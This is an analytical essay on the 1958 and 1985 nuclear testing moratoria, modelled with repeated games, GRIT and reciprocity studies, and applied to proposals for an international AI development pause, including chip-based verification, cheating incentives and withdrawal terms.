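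American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably carried out experiments that break the zero-yield rule. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to muffle the explosion. AMAC's *China's Secret Nuclear Expansion Sparks Alarm Before Xi's White House Visit*, an article by an American conservative group that thinks the danger is being neglected, reports that he said seismic data ruled out an earthquake or mining. China denies the charge. Rombach and Wirth, in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a paper for a German research institute, still treat it as unconfirmed.

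The network cannot settle such disputes. Kommersant puts its detection limit at an explosion of about 500 tons, more than two million times the largest hydronuclear release at Los Alamos. A larger explosion could also escape notice if it were muffled. Kommersant also cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that American and Chinese officials had been discussing the charge confidentially in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments, an official version of the monitoring that private scientists had arranged with Moscow in 1986.

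The United States was also trying to improve its ability to detect tests. On 30 September NNSA (2026), which runs the American weapons laboratories, announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help detect small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that the charge was in a large cavity about 300 metres down, to imitate decoupling. Better seismology would narrow the range of tests that a government could hide, but it could not detect tests all the way down to zero yield. To cover the smallest tests, the three countries would have to open their test sites to one another and explain what each thinks its moratorium forbids, as the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* recommends.

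### Where things stood in November 2026

The Soviet Union conducted its last acknowledged explosive nuclear test in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. No one has published proof that Russia, the United States or China has secretly conducted one since.

However, some of the conditions that helped the halts last have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The United States is designing new warheads again, and a Senate committee has proposed $77 million for a bomb called the B94, the first with an entirely new designation in decades. A government with new weapons to certify has more reason to test, but designers now have substitutes for testing that they lacked in 1985, so neither development means that a test is coming.

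Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* found no concrete agreement on arms control. Their joint statement does not mention nuclear testing (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

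## Models of reciprocal restraint applied to the two halts

No court could enforce the promises of 1958 or 1985, so a government would keep to a halt only as long as it preferred the halt to the consequences of testing. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers an exact way to express that condition. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players gain by cooperating but each could gain more, for a while, by exploiting the other.

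### A testing halt as a repeated game

Suppose two rival governments choose in each period whether to test. If both refrain, each gets a benefit of c for that period. If both test, each gets d. If only one tests, it gets g and its rival gets less than d. Because g > c > d, both governments prefer a mutual halt to mutual testing, but each would most like to test alone.

If the two governments had to choose only once, both would test. In a repeated game, a government that breaks the halt also loses the halt's later benefits. Suppose its rival needs L periods to respond, after which both test permanently. Governments usually value later benefits less, so a benefit one period away is worth a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same benefit today, a benefit two periods away is worth δ², and so on.

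Keeping the halt for ever is then worth

c + cδ + cδ² + … = c / (1 − δ)

Breaking it brings g for L periods and d after that, which is worth

[g(1 − δ^L) + dδ^L] / (1 − δ)

The halt holds if keeping it is worth at least as much as breaking it. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (g − c) / (g − d)

Patience (a δ close to 1) and a quick response (a small L) make the condition easier to satisfy, while a bigger reward for testing alone makes it harder. The table applies the condition to invented benefits. Nobody has measured these benefits for a real government, so the numbers only illustrate how the condition behaves.

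| Benefits | (g − c)/(g − d) | Longest lag the halt survives at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5, c = 3, d = 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| Testing alone is worth more: g = 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods | 1 period |
| Testing alone is worth less: g = 4 | 0.33 | 10 periods | 4 periods |
| The halt is worth less than mutual testing: c = 0.5 | 1.13 | The halt never holds | The halt never holds |

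For example, with the benefits in the top row and δ = 0.9, δ⁶ is 0.53, which is above the required 0.50, but δ⁷ is only 0.48.

The response lag, L, is the time the rival needs to detect a test plus the time it needs to prepare its own. If detection takes one period and preparation takes six, L is 7 and the halt fails. Instant detection would cut L to 6, just enough for the halt to survive. If the rival could prepare in two periods, the halt would survive even if detection took four.

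If the rival never detects a test, L is infinite and δ^L is zero. The halt then holds only if testing in secret is worth no more than the halt. This condition can be met because a government can hide only small tests, which are usually worth less to it than large ones.

### What the game implies about 1961 and 1985

After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States took 236 days, or about 0.65 of a year, to respond with atmospheric tests. If a period is a year and δ is 0.9, δ^L is 0.93. With the benefits in the top row of the table, the halt should have survived easily. Breaking it would have been worthwhile only if g rose from 5 to more than 31, or if c fell from 3 to below about 1.3, which would make the halt barely better than mutual testing. Low American readiness made leaving more attractive to Khrushchev, but it is unlikely to have been his whole reason.

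The Berlin crisis could have made Khrushchev less patient. A leader who discounted the future by a tenth each month, rather than each year, would have broken the halt even if the benefits had stayed the same.

Khrushchev may also have expected the halt to end soon. Suppose that in each period there is a probability q that the halt collapses for some other reason, and that both sides then test. The condition stays the same except that δ(1 − q) replaces δ. With a δ of 0.9 and a q of 10%, the longest lag the halt can survive falls from six periods to three. In the 1961 example, with a yearly δ of 0.9, a leader would break the halt if he put the chance of collapse within a year above roughly 60%. Khrushchev could well have thought it that high in July 1961, given how many Americans were publicly calling for tests, so calls to prepare for a rival's exit can help cause that exit.

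Reagan's refusal corresponds to the bottom row of the table, because his directive of December 1985 implied that he valued a mutual halt less than mutual testing. In that case (g − c)/(g − d) is greater than 1, and δ^L can never reach it. Neither better detection nor faster readiness would persuade a government with these preferences to join.

Rivals may also care only about their position relative to each other. In that case a halt that improves one side's position must worsen the other's, but each side can still believe that it will be the one to gain. This is one possible explanation for why American uncertainty about which side would benefit made the first halt easier to begin.

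*The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023) analyses a broader family of such games, including ones with imperfect monitoring and players with different time horizons, and applies them to climate agreements and financial regulation. It concludes that a single strong mechanism rarely secures lasting cooperation, and that policies work better when they both reduce the reward for defecting and lengthen the period over which players expect to gain.

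### McDonnell's three factors

McDonnell, writing for the American research organisation CNA, reached a similar list of causes by asking the same seven questions about each of several historical cases. Besides the first halt, he studied Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, which would have let each superpower photograph the other's military sites from the air, and the American–Soviet understanding of 1964–66 on nuclear weapons in NATO, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

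| McDonnell's question | Open Skies | First halt at the start | First halt by summer 1961 | NATO understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did cooperation succeed? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would one side gain an advantage? | Yes | Disputed | Feared, through Soviet cheating | No |
| Did American officials focus on the long term? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did they think cheating would be easy to hide? | No | No | Yes | No |
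| Did both sides see a common threat? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did American agencies support cooperation? | Yes, so far as anyone consulted them | Yes | No | Divided, then yes |
| Did the result depend mainly on more than two states? | No | No | No | No |

He concluded that relative advantage, time horizons and the ease of cheating were the main drivers, because they varied reliably with success and failure and did not simply follow one another. In the game, relative advantage corresponds roughly to the benefits, the time horizon to δ, and the ease of cheating to the time needed for detection. His list omits readiness, which is a serious gap because slow preparation delayed the American answer in 1961 far more than slow detection did.

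His coding of relative advantage is not quite consistent. In his formal answers, he writes that the United States stood to gain more from the first halt and finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed it, but elsewhere he says that experts disagreed about who would gain. If the formal answer is right, the halt began despite one of the conditions that he thinks prevent cooperation. The documents of 1958 better support coding the advantage as disputed.

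Leaders' time horizons match the outcome in every case, but partly because of how McDonnell measures them. He codes Kennedy as short-sighted from June 1961 because Kennedy had begun planning how to leave the talks and blame Moscow. By then Kennedy thought a treaty was out of reach, so his shorter horizon may have been as much a result of the failure as a cause of it.

Agency support for cooperation also changed almost in step with beliefs about cheating. When American officials thought cheating would be hard to hide, their agencies mostly supported cooperation. By 1961, both the belief and the support had changed. The cases therefore offer little reason to treat only one of them as a cause.

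Three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, and these cases include at most four of them. The comparison can therefore suggest what to look for in another case, but cannot show how much each factor matters or whether one alone is enough to end a halt. Three of the questions also cover only American officials or agencies, although it was the Soviet government that resumed testing.

### Tit-for-tat, GRIT and the spring of 1986

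In the game above, one breach ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is a more forgiving rule, under which a player cooperates at first and then does whatever the rival did last. According to *Reciprocity in International Relations*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod demonstrated that this rule is robust in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But one hostile act can start a long exchange of retaliation. If Eisenhower had followed the rule strictly in November 1958, he would have answered the two late Soviet tests with American ones, and the halt might never have begun. He behaved more like a player of generous tit-for-tat, who sometimes lets an offence pass.

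The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT around 1960 as a strategy for rivals who start out hostile and suspicious. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps that the other can verify. It invites but does not demand a response to each step, and it continues for some time without one. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the rival exploits the steps, the side that began them responds firmly but only in proportion. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to defend itself, so no single step is a great risk.

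Tit-for-tat and GRIT predict different Soviet behaviour in the spring of 1986. A government playing tit-for-tat would have tested as soon as it could after an American test. It would therefore have resumed testing in the autumn of 1985, since the United States had tested eight days into the Soviet halt. A government following GRIT would have continued the halt, perhaps adding conciliatory steps in other areas.

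Gorbachev's threat in March 1986 to end the halt at the next American test was close to tit-for-tat. It departed from GRIT because it made the initiative depend on an immediate American response. The halt also departed from GRIT by starting with a large concession, giving up all tests. Soviet policy moved closer to GRIT when Gorbachev renewed the halt in May, after further tests in Nevada, and when the Soviet Union admitted American seismologists to Kazakhstan that summer, the kind of additional step that Osgood recommended. The Soviet Union returned to tit-for-tat when it resumed testing in February 1987, after an American test.

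The strategies also differ in how they are meant to influence the rival. Tit-for-tat changes the rival's incentives, since the rival knows that a test will bring a test in return. That threat could not have moved Reagan, who did not mind if Moscow tested. GRIT is meant to reduce distrust. Alan Collins, who analysed Gorbachev's policy as an example of GRIT in 1998, thought the halt had begun to do so. Bidgood and Revill accept his judgement and add that the halt helped revive talks on testing, with six expert meetings between July 1986 and July 1987. But distrust was not Reagan's main reason for refusing a halt.

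Long experience of a rival can also work against cooperation. *Reciprocity in International Relations* describes a puzzle that the standard model leaves out. Players who expect to deal with each other for a long time should have more reason to cooperate, but they often also share a long past. For the United States and the Soviet Union in 1985, that past included the Soviet tests of 1961.

The best-known evidence for GRIT comes from 1963. In his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that Kennedy's speech of 10 June, which promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric testing, began a series of matching gestures. The Soviet press printed the speech, Moscow stopped jamming Western broadcasts, and Khrushchev said he would halt production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link ten days after the speech and signed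 the Limited Test Ban in August. Etzioni thought the sequence supported the psychological theory behind GRIT.

Kennedy's speech followed the pattern Osgood described, but it also announced that the three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. Khrushchev was therefore moving towards a treaty before he heard Kennedy's promise. The promise may have improved the atmosphere for the talks, but it cannot have caused Khrushchev to agree to them.

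### Measuring reciprocity

Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, looked for reciprocity in relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onwards. They used events data, in which researchers score each government's reported actions towards another as more or less friendly or hostile. They then applied vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series of scores from its own past and the past of the others. A simplified equation for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union is

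A(t) = k + pA(t − 1) + rS(t − 1) + error

A(t) is how cooperative the United States is in period t, S(t − 1) is how cooperative the Soviet Union was in the previous period, and k is a constant. A positive p means that American policy tends to continue as it was ("policy inertia"). A positive r means that the United States answers cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. A negative r means that it answers cooperation with hostility and gives way under pressure.

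They found that the three powers reciprocated, and that relations had improved by "two steps forward, one step back". They also examined six cooperative initiatives in detail, including Gorbachev's test halt and his conciliatory speech to Asian countries at Vladivostok in July 1986, but not the 1958 halt.

Their result is evidence against the view that great powers simply exploit each other's restraint. It is weaker evidence about whether a rival will match a particular halt, because an average over decades combines speeches, visits, trade and threats. Reagan reciprocated in this broad sense when he answered the Soviet offer of inspectors with a friendlier letter and a proposal for expert talks, but he went on testing. Vector autoregression also shows which actions tend to come first, but not that they caused the later ones. A third event, such as a change of leader, could prompt both governments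 to act at slightly different times.

Later studies found reciprocity common elsewhere, but not enough on its own to bring lasting cooperation. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) applied the same method to 12 pairs of governments or other parties. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict reciprocated, but this did not predict whether their relations improved in the long run. The researchers concluded that regional states had to respond either to each other or to the United States to cooperate more over the long term, but that such responses did not guarantee it. In *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, a study of the Bosnian war, Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) called the opposite of reciprocity, a negative r, "bullying". They thought empirical understanding of reciprocity was still weak.

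### When rivals answer a unilateral step

Bidgood and Revill compared Gorbachev's halt with two other initiatives. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and an international convention banning them followed within two and a half years. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw or destroy most American short-range nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

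These cases suggest that a rival is more likely to reciprocate if both sides are at similar stages of renewing their weapons, and if the first side's step requires a sacrifice, is hard to reverse and builds on recent agreements. In 1991 both countries had largely finished renewing their weapons and had just signed a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces. Bush had also briefed Gorbachev before making his public announcement. The Soviet offer of a testing moratorium in 1985 had few of these advantages.

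The first halt, which they did not study, supports only part of this. Both countries were developing hydrogen bombs quickly in 1958, so they were at broadly similar stages, but neither programme had levelled off. Eisenhower matched the Soviet offer even though it was easy to reverse and followed years of failed disarmament talks. Similar stages may therefore matter more than finished programmes, and a reversible step may be easier to match because the rival can also back out.

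The two successes had causes besides the initiatives. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought had little military value. The Soviet Union signed the convention but went on to build a large biological weapons programme in secret, so its promise did not lead to restraint. In 1991 the Soviet economy was in crisis, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases cannot support general conclusions, and that they cannot tell whether Bush's private briefing, his good relations with Gorbachev or the scale of his cuts did most to convince Moscow.

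### How far the models explain the halts

All these models treat a government as one player with settled aims. In 1958 the Pentagon and the State Department valued a halt differently, and Eisenhower decided between them. In 1986 a majority of the House of Representatives wanted a conditional ban and the president did not, so the American response to the Soviet halt depended on which of them controlled policy. An initiative can change a rival government's behaviour by strengthening one group within it, even if nobody changes their mind.

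Another problem is that analysts can choose the benefits after the event. If a halt holds, they can say that c was high, and if it collapses, that g had risen. The game then predicts nothing, because it fits every outcome. Analysts can avoid this by relying on evidence of leaders' aims that predates their decisions. Reagan's directive of December 1985 is good evidence because it implies that he would refuse every later extension, and he did. For Khrushchev in 1961 there is no comparable document, only conflicting statements and memoirs. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) instead uses the responses that Goldstein and Freeman measured to restrict a formal model of American–Chinese relations.

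Two halts are also too few to separate causes that changed together. Reagan's missile defence programme, the Soviet return to testing in 1961 and the move to underground testing all came between the two offers, and any of them could help explain why the United States accepted one and refused the other.

Changes within each halt are more informative, because fewer other things changed at the same time. McDonnell calls the loss of confidence in detection arguably the most important reason the first halt collapsed. But that halt lasted more than two and a half years after American scientists reported the problems with detection, and Reagan still refused to join the second halt after Gorbachev offered to accept inspectors. Doubts about detection did much to prevent a treaty, but seem to have had less influence on whether governments joined or left a halt.

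## What the two halts suggest about an AI pause

An AI pause would stop developers from building more capable models, but people could keep using existing ones. Proposals differ over which activity should stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an international limit on the compute (total computation) that anyone may use to train a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that two countries stop all research into more capable AI but continue research into making it safe. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics proposed halting production of chips that can train the most advanced ("frontier") models. Members of the group call this a "hardwired pause" in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

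The proposal closest to Gorbachev's 1985 offer comes from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, though he does not draw the parallel. Under his plan in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), one leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs and would move staff to safety research and products. It would resume training if its rivals did not follow.

Calls for a pause date back to at least March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants federal law to slow or "pace" development. On 30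 November he announced that Anthropic would postpone the main stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He may extend the delay if Anthropic's security has not improved enough by January, a condition that does not depend on what rivals do.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered a halt. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said it needed watching (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The two governments had agreed in September to hold regular talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), which China welcomed (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’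 for advancing AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These talks look more like the expert meetings of 1986 than the offers of 1958 or 1985, since both governments expect the competition to continue.

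### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of such lessons point out that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Software is also hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still help people describe a rivalry precisely, take bold proposals seriously and see which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

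The works Hatz describes draw on early plans for international control of atomic energy, on arms treaties and on safety rules for nuclear power, but not on the testing moratoria. Gan and Finke also compare an AI pause with treaties. Any lesson from the halts of 1958 and 1985 is therefore mostly an inference. Scholars Hatz cites also warn that single historical cases are weak evidence, because nobody can rerun them with one thing changed.

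### The date of the offer and the leader's advantage

In 1958 each side wanted the halt to begin after its own test series. AI developers also work in cycles of preparing a large training run, carrying it out, and then testing and selling the model. A company gives up less by pausing just after a run than just before one, so rivals would probably argue about the start date as Eisenhower and Khrushchev did.

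Eisenhower finished his own test series before halting, an approach that would work less well for AI. The tests of autumn 1958 gave both countries' laboratories data to analyse. A company that completes one more training run has a more capable model, which it can sell throughout the pause and use to speed up its research afterwards. Letting every company finish could therefore widen the lead that the pause preserves.

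It is also clearer now who leads than it was in 1958, when American experts disagreed about which side a halt would favour, and their uncertainty helped the halt begin. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Hatz draws a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to cement American dominance.

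The first testing halt suggests that a country that is behind will sometimes agree to stop. The Soviet Union seemed to be behind in 1958, yet it proposed a halt and later kept to one. But it could leave whenever it liked, and it already had hydrogen bombs, so being behind did not leave it defenceless. China might likewise accept a short pause that it could end, but refuse a treaty with no end date.

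### What counts as the halted act

The governments of 1958 never agreed on what a nuclear test was, but this left only very small experiments in doubt. A compute limit would leave a much larger gap. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under it, because developers could still find better training data and more efficient algorithms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a limit on the first and largest stage of training as their example, but warn that governments may later have to cover further training of finished models and the computing used to run them.

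The American hydronuclear experiments, some of which probably contributed to a new warhead, suggest how laboratories would use such a gap. An AI laboratory could use many small training runs to find a better method, then apply it at full scale when the pause ended. Each gain in efficiency would also let it build a stronger model within the limit. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its own delay, and Amodei concedes that this will win back some of the lost time.

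Governments could instead ban AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help. Finke considers this but notes that nobody has a definition that would hold up if developers tried to get around it. Eisenhower faced a similar choice over underground tests in 1960 and set the limit at what he thought instruments could detect.

A company that pauses alone has an easier task because, Irving says, it could define the pause by its own teams and projects and refine the definition with others later. A rival that had promised to match the pause would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the first company had really stopped, and Irving thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. Eisenhower, by contrast, knew within days that the Soviet Union had tested in November 1958, and only had to decide how to respond.

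### Finding a hidden training run

Studies of AI verification concentrate on the chips because a training run sends out no signal comparable to the ground shaking or debris from a nuclear explosion. Scher and Thiergart would begin by locating the chips. Inspectors could count them in each data centre and install cameras, or servers around the world could measure how quickly each chip responds to establish roughly where it is.

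Inspectors would then need evidence that these chips were not training a large model. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of it on computers both sides trusted. Inspectors could also restrict the data connections between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement:

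- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The study found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle it identified, but much of the equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it. The last three methods need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

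That restriction may be tolerable, because the most advanced models require far more. The academics behind the hardwired pause estimate that training a model significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. As with nuclear testing, a large violation is much harder to hide than a small one.

But Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could spread a large run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. This would raise the same problem as the underground cavity of 1959, which made a large test look small. Better algorithms would worsen the problem by reducing the number of chips a given model needs. AI monitors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller projects, whereas an explosion of a given size in a given rock produces the same signal every year.

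Mauricio Baker, the 2025 study's lead author, had made the optimistic case in 2023, after examining how governments verified nuclear agreements. In Hatz's summary, verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than problems arms controllers have solved before, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, is less hopeful. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris said the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today. Several writers covered in Hatz's review also doubt that anyone could monitor software as inspectors monitor nuclear material, because software spreads and changes easily.

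The two camps mostly agree on the present state of the technology. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round the chip-based methods for now, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods in their report to need years of work. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. Such access revives Khrushchev's objection, because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see secrets worth stealing. Baker and colleagues try to answer it with devices that check a data centre's work without revealing the models or data. Nobody has shown that such devices would satisfy two rival governments.

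What happened with seismology in 1958–63 is a reason to do this research before negotiations start. American confidence in detection fell in the middle of the Geneva talks, and better methods came only after the governments had settled into their positions on inspection.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

In 1961 the Soviet Union prepared its tests while still observing the halt. If chip production continued during an AI pause, both sides would be preparing to leave the pause even without deciding to, because each new data centre would make a later training run faster. Gan's model estimates how much this build-up would shorten the time a country has to respond to a rival's cheating.

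The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. Compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so each side's capacity for research doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumes, its speed is

own research + δ × gap

The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. The second term is diffusion, which is what the follower picks up from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month (10.6% in the example). At first it provides 81% of the follower's progress, but its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it started only six months behind.

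The longer both sides have paused, the more compute the follower can use when it starts to cheat, and the sooner it catches up. Gan then asks whether monitoring could still deter it. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and its waiting rival gets 0.6. These benefits are invented, but they have the same order as those in the repeated game. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

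e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.68

So mw must be at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32% chance of discovery. If five of 100 suspicious events were secret tests, as in the earlier calculation, about eight random inspections a year would have given that chance. The Soviet offer of three would have given 14%. The comparison depends on invented benefits, but it illustrates why Herter could hope that an imperfect system would deter secret tests.

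In the example, monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | m needed to deter cheating | Benefit of the pause after monitoring costs (a race gives 1.0) |
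|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months when the pause is 18.9 months old. After that, enough monitoring to deter the follower would cost more than the pause is worth, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

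Gan stresses that the date depends on chosen inputs. Changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
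| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and only a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Two further assumptions matter even more: the main example puts the risk of a catastrophe at 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause. Elsewhere Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a race carries an 80% risk. A leader facing that risk would at first rather wait than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The pause could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

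In the example, being overtaken, even for a while, also counts as a serious loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the highest level of capability first. If only that final level matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

American readiness to answer a Soviet test declined during the 1958–61 halt, whereas in an AI pause both the ability to cheat and the ability to respond would probably grow with the supply of chips. Kennedy refused to keep weapon scientists on standby, but AI companies could use their chips to serve customers and move their researchers to safety work, as Anthropic is doing with dozens of engineers. Staying ready would cost them much less, but it would also make it easier to leave the pause suddenly.

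The hardwired pause would address the cause of Gan's clock, which is the growing supply of chips suitable for training. If that supply stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking, at least in the model. The academics who propose the pause think a halt to production is enforceable because so few firms can make the necessary equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Chipmakers would switch to chips that run approved models but are impractical for training, and the older chips would gradually go out of use. By contrast, both countries' bomb factories kept working during the testing halts.

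### Outsiders and the way out

Finke discusses how an outsider could upset an AI agreement, much as the French tests complicated the first halt. In Finke's example, the NATO countries and China sign an agreement, and a country outside it then acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke would let members withdraw with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. If there were no capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

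Finke's outsider could matter more than France did, because it might soon match the leading signatories, whereas a few French tests could not bring France level with the superpowers. The outsider could also use a stolen copy of a finished model, a danger with no direct nuclear equivalent, as Hatz notes in a review. But a data centre takes months to build, and the chips come from a narrow supply chain that the members might control. To avoid a dispute like the one over what "Western powers" meant, an agreement could name the outsiders whose conduct would release its members, and state how large their projects would have to be. Finke does not discuss this precaution.

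Finke mainly asks how a pause should end if it succeeds. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover members that want to leave early. Finke proposes "relaxation conditions", each of which would raise the compute limit by a step. Finke judges these conditions by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can check them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before.

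No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to check and has many precedents, but the risk may not have fallen by then, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research would track the risk better, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. A period without AI accidents is easier to measure, but someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident, and safe use of limited models is weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

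Finke therefore recommends a five-year pause, during which a new international body would work out the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

A five-year term would give opponents fewer chances to end the pause than the short American promises of 1958–59, which came up for renewal twice in 14 months. But in Gan's main example, a pause can hold for less than a third of those five years. The two proposals are compatible only if governments also slow the growth of compute, make monitoring cheaper or find another way to lengthen the response window.

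Harris doubts there will be a treaty, because the US Senate would have to approve it. He expects Trump and Xi to deal directly with each other after an AI disaster that kills many people. Such a deal would be closer to the first testing halt than to Finke's agreement. It could begin within weeks, as Eisenhower's halt did, but either leader could end it within days.

### The cost of pausing alone

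The Soviet Union gave up tests in 1985–87 but kept all its existing weapons. A company that pauses AI development alone also keeps its existing models, but these lose value as rivals release better ones. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that pauses alone would lose customers, investors and its best researchers, and that no company therefore wants to be first. OpenAI states in its safety rules that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

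A government could hold out longer. In Gan's main example, a leading country that pauses alone has 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it uses that time for safety research, the risk of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% under a mutual pause of the same length. Gan assumes that the first country to reach the highest level of capability can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%.

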